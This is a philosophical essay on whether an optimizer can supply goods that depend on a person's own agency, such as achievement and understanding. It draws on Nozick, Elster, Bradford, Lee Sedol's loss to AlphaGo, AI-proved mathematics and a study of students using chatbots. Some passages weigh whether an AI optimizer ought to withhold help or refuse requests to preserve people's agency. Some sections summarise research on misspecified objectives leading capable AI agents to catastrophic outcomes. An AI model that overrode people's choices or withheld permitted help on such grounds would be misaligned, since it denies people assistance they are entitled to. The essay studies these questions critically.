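# Goods that depend on a person's own agency, and whether an optimizer can supply them

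## The question and Nozick's result machine

Some goods seem to depend on a person's own agency. An achievement has to be the person's own work, and something similar appears to hold of understanding a subject, running one's own life, and winning another person's love. Philosophers count most of these among the things that make a life go well. It is unclear whether an agent, human or artificial, that could give people nearly everything else could also give them these goods, or what it should do if it cannot. Robert Nozick encountered this puzzle in *The Experience Machine*, a short section of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he imagined three machines, each supplying something the previous one lacked.

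Nozick's experience machine gives its users any experience they like. Users float in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate their brains so that they feel they are writing a great novel or making a friend. They choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While inside, they don't know they are in a tank. Nozick expected his readers to decline to use the machine, and he gave three reasons. First, people want to do certain things, not only to feel as if they are doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no fact about whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave or kind. Third, they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people could construct.

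The transformation machine satisfies the wish to be a certain sort of person by turning its users into whoever they would like to be, so long as they remain the same individuals. Nozick thought that nobody would use it to become brave and witty and then enter the experience machine, so people must want something besides experience and character. They may want to make a difference in the world, so Nozick also imagined the result machine, which "produces in the world any result you would produce" and adds the user's share to any joint effort.

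The University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine*, a page for philosophy students, describes someone who uses the transformation machine to become a highly talented doctor, the result machine to produce a cure for the common cold, and the experience machine to have the experience of discovering that cure through years of research. (Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"* (2013) treats the result machine as doing all three jobs by itself.) Nozick still objects, even though the cure and the talent are real and the research felt real. He is disturbed by all such machines' "living of our lives for us", and doubts that adding a fourth machine with another function could answer this objection. He suggests that we may want "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality".

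Nozick argued for this only briefly, remarking that it connects with free will and with causal accounts of knowledge, on which a true belief counts as knowledge only if the facts caused it in the right way. In *The Examined Life* (1989) he added that people want to explore reality and respond to it, to alter it and create something new in it, and to choose freely rather than merely seem to choose.

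The doctor's case is complicated because she falsely believes that she found the cure. People who recoil from her life may be reacting to that false belief, as they would in another of Nozick's 1989 examples, where an artist's critics and friends only pretend to admire the work. We can isolate what agency contributes by considering the result machine without the tank. The machine makes the cure openly, and a doctor who would have found it after twenty years of work reads about it in the newspaper. She believes nothing false, and the world contains the same result she would have produced, so if her life still lacks something, it is having found the cure herself.

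The intuition is much less firm here. Most people would refuse to float in a tank for life, or say they would, but hardly anyone would want the cure kept from patients for the doctor's sake. So Nozick's refusal of the tank does not automatically extend to the result machine. Whether it does depends on what kind of good the doctor has lost and how much it matters.

### Lists of goods, and what an optimizer does with a gap

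Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good for a person in itself, not merely for what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the usual division of theories into three. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants, or would want if fully informed. Objective list theorists hold that several things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

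Nozick used his machines to argue against hedonism, and many philosophers took them as a reason to prefer a desire theory, because the woman in the tank wants to write a great novel and no novel exists. The result machine makes that position harder to defend. It would satisfy a desire for a great novel to exist but not a desire to have written one, so a desire theorist has to say which of these desires counts and why.

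The problem is easier to see in objective-list theories. Fletcher's *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Rice's *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) gives loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure as examples. Both lists include achievement, and several of their other entries are at least candidates for what we can call self-authored goods, which a person has only if their own agency played the right part in bringing them about.

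The two lists differ, and any list is open to the objection that it leaves something out (the omission objection). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a critic can defeat the claim that well-being consists only in friendship and pleasure by showing that knowledge also makes people better off. Fletcher describes a test for omissions in which we imagine two people with identical bundles of goods, add the suspected good to one bundle, and ask whether the two are still equally well off. He treats the verdict only as evidence, because the new item may already be on the list under another name. Knowledge, for instance, might seem to be missing from his own list when the real benefit is achieving one's intellectual goals.

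An omission from a philosopher's list does little harm, since a critic spots it and the author adds a line. It does far more harm once somebody gives the list to an optimizer, meaning any agent that steers the world towards outcomes ranked high by the objective its designers set it to maximize. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, begin with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because he had not made an exception for food. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, resources are limited, and the optimizer's objective includes only some of the attributes. They prove that if the optimizer settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to improve an included attribute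 and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of these four attributes, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares to at most 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. An optimizer that maximizes only the sum of revenue and engagement quality pushes those two to about 7.1 each and leaves nothing for the others, so the total drops to about 14. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell traced such a system over time, overall utility rose at first and only later fell, so early results would have looked encouraging. They also prove that if no attribute can change without limit while overall utility stays above a given level,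 then omitting any attribute can cause an arbitrarily large loss, provided that attribute can fall far enough.

Achievement fits this model imperfectly, because it falls to its minimum only if it competes with the goods on the list. It often does, because the scarce resource is the task itself. Once an optimizer has cured a disease, no doctor can be the one to cure it, and an optimizer whose objective includes health but not achievement has no reason to wait for a doctor to do it. But people can keep solving crosswords without harming anyone's health, so an optimizer with health as its objective can leave crosswords alone unless it has a use for the hours people spend on them.

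### Naming a good and handing it over

The obvious remedy is to add achievement to the list, but whether that helps depends on how the optimizer interprets the new entry. If a designer forgets achievement, the optimizer takes over every task it can do better than people, which is the problem raised in the omission objection. If the designer includes achievement but has the optimizer count the novels, medals and cures in each person's life, the optimizer produces these things and assigns them to people. It then becomes Nozick's result machine, even though its list is complete.

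A definition from recent work on AI safety helps to locate the mistake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a reward as consequentialist when it depends only on the outcome, so that an outcome is equally desirable however it came about. Their main result concerns a different danger. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed objective of this kind brings about disaster, and under which a designer could prevent it only by supplying a prohibitively large amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions; the harm comes from competence. That is the omission objection in a severe form, and it is a problem about what the designer failed to convey. The second designer's trouble would remain even if she had conveyed the name and the weight of every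 good, because an objective that cannot tell a cure the doctor found from a cure somebody handed her will treat the two as the same. (The outcome in Marklund and colleagues' model may itself be a whole sequence of events, which leaves room for objectives that do look at how things came about.)

Defenders of objective lists can fairly reply that the list was right and the optimizer misapplied it. Fletcher notes that achieving something involves succeeding in one's own aim, and that every item on his list has the person's own attitudes as a component. On that account, the newspaper-reading doctor has no achievement to count. This seems correct as a defence of the theory of well-being, but it does not much help the designer, who still has to build an optimizer that applies the achievement entry as Fletcher does.

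A second reply is weaker. Critics often call objective lists paternalistic, and Fletcher answers that the fact that something would be good for a person implies nothing about whether to impose it on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that one can hold a demanding view of well-being and still forbid all interference with how people live. That answer works for a theory, which contains no instructions, but an optimizer with the list as its objective is instructed to bring about as much of what is on the list as it can.

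### Three claims about supplied goods

People who worry about the result machine may have any of three things in mind, and they are easy to run together.

According to the impossibility claim, a good that depends on a person's own agency ceases to exist when an optimizer supplies it. Someone who wants to run a marathon gets nothing of what they wanted from a lift to the finishing line, because they have not run a marathon even if they receive a medal.

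The milder discount claim is that the supplied good still exists but is worth less. Suppose a man does the Saturday crossword and his wife solves the four hardest clues. He has solved most of it and can take some satisfaction in that, though less than if he had finished it alone.

The crowding-out claim is that people with access to help lose the habit of exercising the agency that the good needs. A driver who moves to a new city and follows spoken directions on every journey may never learn its streets, even though nobody has stopped her from learning them and no single journey did any harm.

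The two claims call for different conduct. If the impossibility claim is true of some good, an optimizer that wants people to have that good wastes its effort by producing the end state. It can mark out the course and hand out water, but the runner has to do the running. It may still offer lifts to people who only want to get across town, since they are not after that good. Under the discount claim, whether to help depends on how much people would gain and lose. One doctor's small loss of satisfaction matters far less than twenty years of illness for everybody else, but solving four crossword clues sooner is worth almost nothing to anyone, so there the optimizer does better to keep quiet. It therefore has to estimate the discount, and it will often be right to help anyway.

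Crowding out is harder to act on because it does not show up in any single decision. An optimizer could find that answering each request for directions does more good than harm, and after some years have a city full of drivers who cannot navigate on their own. How it makes help available therefore matters, including whether it waits for a request, gives a hint before an answer, or occasionally suggests a journey without directions. It also matters whether people actually stop exercising their abilities, which only observation can establish. If they do stop and say they are content to, an optimizer that refuses their requests to preserve their navigation skills is overriding their choice in order to protect their agency. The impossibility and discount claims do not by themselves lead to this awkward position.

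The claims are also independent of one another. Someone can accept that nobody else can run their marathon for them and still think that marathons don't matter much.

### Elster's by-products

Self-authored goods resemble the states that the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster discussed in *States That Are Essentially By-Products*, a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). These states can come about only as by-products of actions with some other purpose, because trying to bring them about prevents them. His example is spontaneity, since a person who sets out to be spontaneous is already failing. Trying to sleep likewise keeps an insomniac awake, but that obstacle is causal and not part of what sleep is, so one can imagine people who fall asleep by trying. Elster described two fallacies about such states. The moral fallacy is to pursue them directly because they are desirable. The intellectual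 fallacy is to conclude that anyone who has such a state must have aimed at it.

Other people's admiration belongs here too, since a man who is visibly trying to impress a dinner party does not impress it. The summary of the chapter's later edition, *States that are essentially by-products* (2016), lists as self-defeating any attempt to produce such states in other people by giving orders or by behaving in a way designed to impress.

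In these cases, the aim causes the problem. With self-authored goods the aim is usually fine, and often the good could not exist without it, since nobody runs a marathon as a by-product of doing something else. Those goods depend on who acts. An insomniac cannot get to sleep by trying, but a doctor can put him to sleep with a pill, and it is still sleep. Elster himself treats it as an important objection that technologies might bring about by-product states indirectly, and for sleep at least the objection looks sound. A runner can complete a marathon by trying, but no doctor can do it for her, and the idea of a pill for having run one makes no sense.

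Some goods fall under both descriptions, and these will give an optimizer the most trouble. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) discusses the Chartists, the British movement that campaigned unsuccessfully for a People's Charter. The historian E. P. Thompson had said that Chartism was good for the Chartists because it gave them self-respect. Elster agrees that it did, but adds that they gained self-respect only because they believed they might get the Charter and fought for it in earnest. He thinks the same is true of chess players. A player who claims to play for elegance and not to win is fooling himself, in Elster's view, since only winning moves can be elegant. An optimizer that wanted people to have the Chartists' kind of self-respect could not give it to them directly, because the struggle has to be their own. It also could not openly set them a struggle for the sake of their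 self-respect, because then they would no longer be fighting for a goal like the Charter.

None of this settles how an optimizer ought to behave. It might respect self-authored goods by changing how it helps, without leaving anything undone, and some of these goods may be too slight to justify withholding a cure or even a crossword clue. Two questions remain, and the answers may well differ from one good to the next. Does a complete list of goods still fail as an optimizer's objective? And must the optimizer leave some things undone that it could do, so that people can do them themselves?

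## Achievement: Go after AlphaGo and mathematics after machine proofs

Lee Sedol lost something like what the imaginary doctor loses when she reads about her cure in the newspaper. Lee, a South Korean, won eighteen world titles at Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016 he played five games in Seoul against AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, and lost four of them. He retired in November 2019.

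### What Lee Sedol lost

Lee told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the number one, he would not be at the top because there was "an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). Five years later, he told the New York Times that losing meant "my entire world was collapsing", in an interview reprinted in The Star as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024). The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, which covered the same interview, says he retired because he could no longer enjoy playing.

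These remarks suggest that Lee minded not being the best. He explained himself more fully in an August 2026 interview with the South Korean newspaper Financial News, *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생* (Yeon, 2026). He had expected to inspire people by advancing the technique of Go or setting a direction for the game. Once professionals had to understand and follow AI, he could no longer do that, and the work lost its meaning. He had also learned Go as an art, which should have no right answers, but players were now in effect studying from an answer sheet.

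So Lee had at least two ambitions, to beat other players and to find out how Go should be played. He could still beat other players after AlphaGo, but the program had taken over the work of discovering how the game should be played.

His later remarks are warmer. He told Yeon that he would certainly play AlphaGo again and was honoured to have been the first. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* (2026) quotes him calling the match a stroke of luck that showed him how limited his perspective had been. He also told The Korea Herald (*Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it*) that "the human game can continue" and that human moves carry a personality and emotions that AI lacks.

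### Human Go since 2016

The quality of professional Go play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016, according to *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023). They measured quality by using KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after each human move and after the move it preferred, and a smaller difference meant a better human move. The result is close to the opposite of what we would expect if the crowding-out claim held for professional Go, since players with a superhuman tutor at home would then have gradually stopped working things out for themselves.

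Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorized the programs' moves. When they removed the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. They found it again in moves 21 to 50, when almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. Players also began departing from known sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016, the move that broke with all earlier games was worse than other moves by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance, and afterwards by less than 0.1. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the new moves caused the improvement.

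The games have become harder too. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how far the fate of one part of the board depends on what happens elsewhere. They found that professionals now keep more of these dependencies unresolved than they did before 2016. AlphaGo cannot be the only cause, since the rise began after 2008, when much weaker programs were appearing. Human error rates climb through the late middle game, while those of a mixed group of tournament engines seem to stay low throughout. So professionals have taken on positions they cannot fully handle, which would be surprising if the machines had made them lazy.

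Some evidence points the other way. In online chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that the more AI feedback players had received, the less varied their openings were as a group. In Go, the professional Shin Jin-seo told Asia Today's *알파고 10년, 바둑과 AI시대를 바꾼 시간* that everyone now studies with AI and that he had tried to make his own combative style more like it, though he thinks players should not give up their style altogether. Players have access to the same AI, but Lee said in a lecture that the gap in strength has widened because the top players make the best use of it (Seoul Shinmun, *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌*, 2026).

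These results come from an unusual setting. Professionals may study with an engine but may not consult one during a tournament game, so they have a strong incentive to use it to improve their own play. People who can ask for the answer while performing a task don't have that incentive, and the Go studies provide little evidence about what they will do.

### What makes something an achievement

The philosopher Gwen Bradford gives the standard analysis in her book *Achievement* (2015). An achievement has a process and a product. The product can be a separate thing, such as a novel, or just the completed activity, such as having run a marathon. The process must be difficult, which means it takes enough effort. It must also competently cause the product, which means the person understands well enough how what they are doing leads to the result. A chemist who accidentally knocks two flasks together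 and finds a cure in the puddle has not achieved the cure, even if she worked hard, because she didn't understand how what she was doing would lead to it.

On this analysis, the impossibility claim is true of achievement. The doctor who read about the cure in the newspaper may have worked hard for years, but her work did not cause the cure, and an optimizer cannot change that by giving her the credit.

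In March 2026, Lee told an audience in Seoul that he played the decisive move in his one win against AlphaGo only to trigger a bug in the program. He said he would never have played it against a person and that it went against his whole philosophy of the game (Kim 2026, *AI 바둑 실력은 신의 경지*). The win easily meets Bradford's conditions, since he meant to trigger the bug and succeeded. But it was hardly the kind of Go he had wanted to contribute, which suggests that an achievement can be real without being the one the person was after.

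Bradford's conditions settle whether something is an achievement at all. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm wanted to compare achievements at work, and for that they use four variables:

- the value of the output;
- the person's causal contribution, which must be significant and not a matter of luck;
- the cost of the person's commitment, which includes years of training as well as effort on the day;
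- the voluntariness of what the person does.

None of the four settles the matter by itself. Someone who runs a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something, and people cannot earn more praise by making a task harder for no reason.

Danaher and Nyholm worry that automation opens "achievement gaps", and they distinguish workers who direct machines, maintain them, or follow their orders. In a laboratory that uses an automated system to look for new drugs, for example, a scientist directs the system by choosing the disease and designing the search, a technician keeps the robots running, and an assistant prepares whatever samples the system specifies.

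| | Value of output | Causal contribution | Cost of commitment | Voluntariness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directs the machine | High: a new drug | Large, but smaller if she cannot follow how the system found it | Lower than searching by hand | High, with real choices about the work |
| Maintains the machine | Lower: a working robot | Necessary but indirect | Often considerable | Much as in any job |
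| Follows its orders | Low: a tray of samples | Small, since others would do the same | Sometimes high, but for little | Free to quit, with few choices in the work |

Danaher and Nyholm compare the technician to a musician's road crew, who are indispensable to a performance that somebody else gives. The comparison seems a little harsh, because it depends on counting the working robot as the technician's output. If we count the drug as the whole team's output, she has a share in it. The assistant is worse off, because even a generous view of teamwork leaves him with a part in which his own judgement made no difference.

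The director's high score could fall as machines improve. At the event that The Korea Herald covered, Lee discussed the future of Go with the head of a software company, and a system of AI agents turned their conversation and his spoken commands into a playable Go program in about twenty minutes. Lee thought it was stronger than the AlphaGo he had faced. He directed the work by suggesting features such as smaller boards for beginners, and the output was useful, but he said he "basically did nothing technically". As the machine gets better at filling in what the director leaves out, her contribution and effort can both shrink until she is more like a customer.

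### Replaced or surpassed

A machine can either replace or surpass a person who wants to achieve something. It replaces her if it does the task for her, and surpasses her if she still does the task but the machine does it better. People often treat the two as the same when they say that AlphaGo made human Go pointless and that a drug-finding machine would make a researcher's work pointless.

When a machine replaces a person, her achievement is lost because no process of hers causes the product. When a machine merely surpasses her, what she does still meets every condition in Bradford's analysis. Running a marathon takes as much effort as it did before there were cars, and the runner's legs still carry her to the finish. Shin Jin-seo's victory over another Go professional is just as difficult even though a program on a laptop could beat them both.

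When machines surpass people, they do take away some achievements, namely those that require being better than everyone and everything else. No person can now become the strongest Go player there is, and this was the loss Lee described in 2019. A person can still become the strongest human player, and whether that is enough depends on what the player wanted. It was not enough for Lee, though it evidently was for the professionals who kept playing.

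Lee's other ambition, to show a direction for the game, is a case of replacement. Two players can always play a new game that nobody has won yet, but a discovery can be made for the first time only once. After a program has shown that an opening works, no human can be the first to show it. The same program therefore surpassed Lee as a competitor and replaced him as an explorer, which may explain why he and Shin Jin-seo drew such different conclusions from it.

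Mathematicians are mostly explorers in this sense, so we should expect machine proofs to cost them more than AlphaGo cost most Go players.

### Mathematics in 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of $1 million. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find its solution, and formalizing and checking it took another 17 hours.

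People were already close to solving the problem. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer said everyone had expected it to be the next of the seven to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that they allege OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

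On October 6 OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, which it groups into 372 families of results. It had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and kept the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It is unclear how many will hold up. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a company representative said about half the results were released before they were fully verified. The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings, International Business Times adds. OpenAI also claims that a single agent solved such problems in one attempt. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants that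 claim treated as unverified until others can replicate it with the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

Suppose that most of the results are correct. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote of one of them, a partial advance on the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal", referring to mathematics' most famous prize. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes the remark as a measure of how good the result is. The remark also shows that it is hard to find a person who achieved the result, even though the output is as valuable as ever.

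The person who typed in the problem can't be credited with the result. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, so this person contributed little and put in little effort. The engineers have a better claim, but their achievement is building the model. Danaher and Nyholm made the same point about AlphaGo, whose designers built a remarkable program but did not think of its winning moves. Some of the credit may belong to people whom the papers don't mention. When OpenAI released an earlier batch of ten results in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them.

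Most of the mathematicians' complaints in these reports are about whether anyone now understands more than before. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Understanding a proof one did not find is a separate good from achievement. But Maynard also regrets that the episode became a "scrappy, messy battle" when it could have shown what people and AI can do in collaboration, which is closer to a complaint about achievement. In a collaboration, Buckmaster and Alpöge might have kept a share of the result.

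The timing of the release shows the difference between surpassing someone and replacing her. In September OpenAI said that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but did not say which. Suppose a mathematician finished a proof of one of them on October 5, after six years of work, without knowing that an unpublished machine-written proof already existed. Her work was difficult and it competently caused her proof, so by Bradford's standard she achieved it. The machine had only surpassed her. If OpenAI had published a day earlier, it would have replaced her as the one who settled the question, even though her six years of work would have been the same.

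An optimizer could solve whatever it likes and still protect the mathematician's achievement, in Bradford's sense, by keeping quiet. But her contribution seems smaller once we know that the theorem would have appeared the next day without her, and she might well feel that the optimizer had made a fool of her. Anyone who needed the theorem would also have had to wait.

### Finding other achievements

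A 2023 reply to Danaher and Nyholm in *AI and Society* argues that automation can redistribute achievement or replace one achievement with another, rather than eliminate it. It also argues that some supposed achievement gaps are better described as autonomy gaps. The point about autonomy fits the laboratory assistant well. If he chose which samples to prepare and why, his job would improve even if he contributed no more to the drug than before.

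It is plausible, too, that achievement will spread to more people. Someone who could never have written a computer program may now design one and see it work, and if she puts enough thought into the design, she has achieved something she couldn't have before. It is not yet clear how much of that thinking the tools will leave to her.

Swaps are harder to assess. A mathematician who can no longer be the first to prove a theorem might instead turn 166 unreadable pages into an argument that people can follow, which would be difficult and valuable. A student starting out today could make that her ambition and lose nothing. Someone who has spent ten years on the problem can't swap so easily, because she wanted to solve it. The swap also lasts only as long as machines explain proofs badly, and OpenAI has said it wants to fix that.

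### Suits on games

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave a more durable answer in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the rules, such as getting a ball into a hole in the ground. Its rules forbid the most efficient means, such as carrying the ball there by hand. Players accept the rules because doing so makes the activity possible.

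This explains why a machine that surpasses people at a game does so little harm to it. Golfers already knew of more efficient ways to get the ball into the hole than hitting it with a club. A Go player who leaves the engine off is also refusing a more efficient means, and she can keep refusing it however strong engines become.

Suits thought that games would remain once technology had supplied everything else. In his utopia, houses appear on request and computers already store all scientific truths, but one man still wants to build houses and another to discover truths, and Suits lets them. The scientist turns science into a game by declining to look up the answers, like someone doing a crossword. Mathematicians could do the same with any theorem in OpenAI's release, and success would be an achievement.

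But many of them would feel that they had exchanged a contribution for a hobby. Lee could have gone on winning games, but he missed being useful to Go. Near the end of Suits's book, the Grasshopper fears that most people will not find life worth living unless they believe they are doing something useful, and that they will start telling themselves that their homemade houses and theories are needed after all. A further question is whether a life can be filled with what Nick Bostrom calls artificial purposes, which are aims that people adopt only to have something to strive for. Games require very little restraint from an optimizer, which has to stay out of the game while people are playing but can act freely elsewhere.

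### Is effort worth anything?

All of this assumes that difficulty makes an achievement better, which one can reasonably doubt. In most of life, effort is a drawback. We pay people for it and buy machines to avoid it. If two surgeons get the same result and one finds the operation exhausting, nobody thinks her patient fared better. Danaher and Nyholm themselves allow that finding an easier way to do something can be an achievement. Perhaps people praise effort only because difficult things have usually been useful, and they should stop praising it when those things are no longer useful.

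Bradford replies with a form of perfectionism, the view that it is good for people to exercise well the capacities characteristic of human beings. She counts both reason and the will among these capacities. Doing something difficult exercises the will intensely, and she holds that this is good in itself, whatever the product is worth. Her view can accept what we say about the surgeons. Healing the patient matters most in an operating theatre, and wasted effort detracts from that, even if overcoming the difficulty makes the surgeon's own life a little better.

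The reply also explains why people admire someone who has rowed alone across an ocean that she could have flown over. The reply works less well for effortless talent. If Mozart wrote an opera more easily than a lesser composer would have, his opera does not seem a lesser achievement. A defender of Bradford can say that Mozart made the effort earlier, in years of practice, but then the theory depends on his biography in a way that our admiration does not. And someone who carries a boulder up a hill and down again every day exercises his will as intensely as the rower. Bradford's theory implies that this has some value. That may be true, but if so, the value of sheer effort must be fairly small.

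A small value can decide a case when nothing weighs against it, such as whether to solve the last four clues of a crossword oneself, but not whether a machine should cure cancer. A scientist who has spent her life on the disease might feel a pang on learning that a machine had cured it overnight, but she would be badly confused about her own work if she wanted the machine to wait, since her aim was to stop people dying.

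So far, the Navier–Stokes proof is closer to the crossword than to the cure. Buckmaster thinks that a deeper understanding of the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft, but the published proof has not provided that understanding. If OpenAI had waited a year for the people who were close to a proof, the world would so far have lost very little of practical use.

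## Understanding: students and programmers who are given the answers

If the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, mathematicians now know the answer to a question they had failed to resolve for decades, but hardly any of them can explain why it is the answer. Similarly, students who copy their algebra from a chatbot and programmers who paste in code they haven't read have what their teacher or employer asked for, but they may not understand it.

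### How understanding differs from knowledge

A person can know a great deal about the American Civil War, such as the dates of battles and the names of generals, without understanding it. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig thinks she lacks a grasp of how these pieces of information explain and bear on one another. His account is about understanding whole subjects, such as politics, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*. Other philosophers ask what it takes to understand why one particular thing is so.

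In Fordham Now's *Understanding ‘Understanding’*, Stephen Grimm similarly describes understanding as "grasping how things are connected", which is different from merely agreeing that something is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), he thinks that someone who grasps a structure can anticipate how changing one part would change the others. A mechanic who understands engines, for instance, can make sense of one she has never seen before.

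Kvanvig and Grimm disagree about whether someone can gain understanding by luck. Most philosophers think that a belief that is true by accident is not knowledge. Kvanvig imagines someone with dyslexia who reads a history of the Comanche that is full of errors, and who happens to misread every error as a truth. He thinks this reader could still come to understand Comanche history. Grimm (2006) argues in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* that such accidents can prevent understanding just as they prevent knowledge, and that understanding is therefore a kind of knowledge, even though grasping is a different mental act from believing.

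Alison Hills is more specific about what grasping involves. In her view, someone who understands why something is so has the relation between the reason and the conclusion under their control, which takes several abilities. They can follow another person's explanation and give it in their own words. They can draw the conclusion from the reasons, or find the reasons when given the conclusion. They can also do the same in a new but similar case.

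We can apply this list to a student who learns why the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. Her teacher tells her it is because the numbers form pairs with equal totals. She believes him, and he is right, so she can now truthfully say why the formula holds. But she may have no idea how the pairs lead to the formula.

The teacher therefore writes the numbers in a row and writes them again underneath in reverse order. Every column now adds up to n + 1, and there are n columns, so the two rows together come to n(n + 1) and a single row comes to half of that. If the student follows each step, she has the first of Hills's abilities. It is harder to tell whether she can explain the formula in her own words, because she may just repeat his. He could ask her what happens if she folds a single row in half and one number is left without a partner. (In the row from 1 to 9 that number is 5,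 which is half of 10, so the formula still works.)

To test the student on a new case, the teacher could ask her to add 7, 10, 13 and so on up to 34. She can't use the formula she memorized, but she can still use the reasoning behind it. The ten numbers form five pairs, working from the outside in, and each pair adds up to 41, so the total is 205. He could also give her 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, where 1 and 16 make 17 but 2 and 8 make only 10. If she understands the formula, she will see that pairing fails here because the gaps between the numbers are unequal. A student who can do all of this understands why the formula holds, and one who can only follow the teacher's steps understands it a little.

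### Can a teacher hand understanding over?

A passenger who knows that the next train leaves at 4:15 can pass on that knowledge just by telling someone. Myles Burnyeat held that understanding does not normally pass between people this way. Linda Zagzebski argues that this is because each person has to see the connections first hand. Hills argues that it is because understanding consists of abilities, which people rarely acquire by being told about them. She also uses this to explain why it can seem odd to take someone's word on a moral question.

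Other philosophers think understanding can pass between people quite easily. Grimm gives the example of someone who arrives late for a meeting and says "traffic". Her colleagues understand at once why she is late, because they already know how traffic holds people up. Similarly, a student who is used to rearranging sums might need only two sentences to understand the pairing trick. Allan Hazlett observes that people pass on knowledge all the time, even though nobody can believe something for another person either.

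Hazlett's remark bears on the impossibility claim. "Nobody can understand the formula for her" differs from "nobody can run the marathon for her", because a marathon requires the runner to cover the whole distance herself, while understanding the formula requires only that the student end up with certain abilities. A good teacher may supply most of the effort of getting her there. How well a machine can do the same is an empirical question that several recent experiments address.

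### A thousand students and two chatbots

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic and the students worked on practice problems. They then took a closed-book exam in which every problem closely resembled one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

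The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only during the practice. Some classes had just their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. The researchers instructed it to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, with a much longer prompt. Teachers supplied the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and the researchers instructed GPT Tutor to ask what the student had already tried, give small hints, and never give the full solution. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, includes the prompts for a problem about finding a line parallel to another. GPT Tutor was to start by asking a student who had made no progress what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

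The average marks below are out of 100. For each of the two chatbots, the figure is the average for the classes without a chatbot plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with GPT Base did 48 per cent better than the textbook group in practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam. Students with GPT Tutor did 127 per cent better in practice, but their exam results were indistinguishable from the textbook group's. The hints seem to have prevented the harm without teaching students more than the textbook did.

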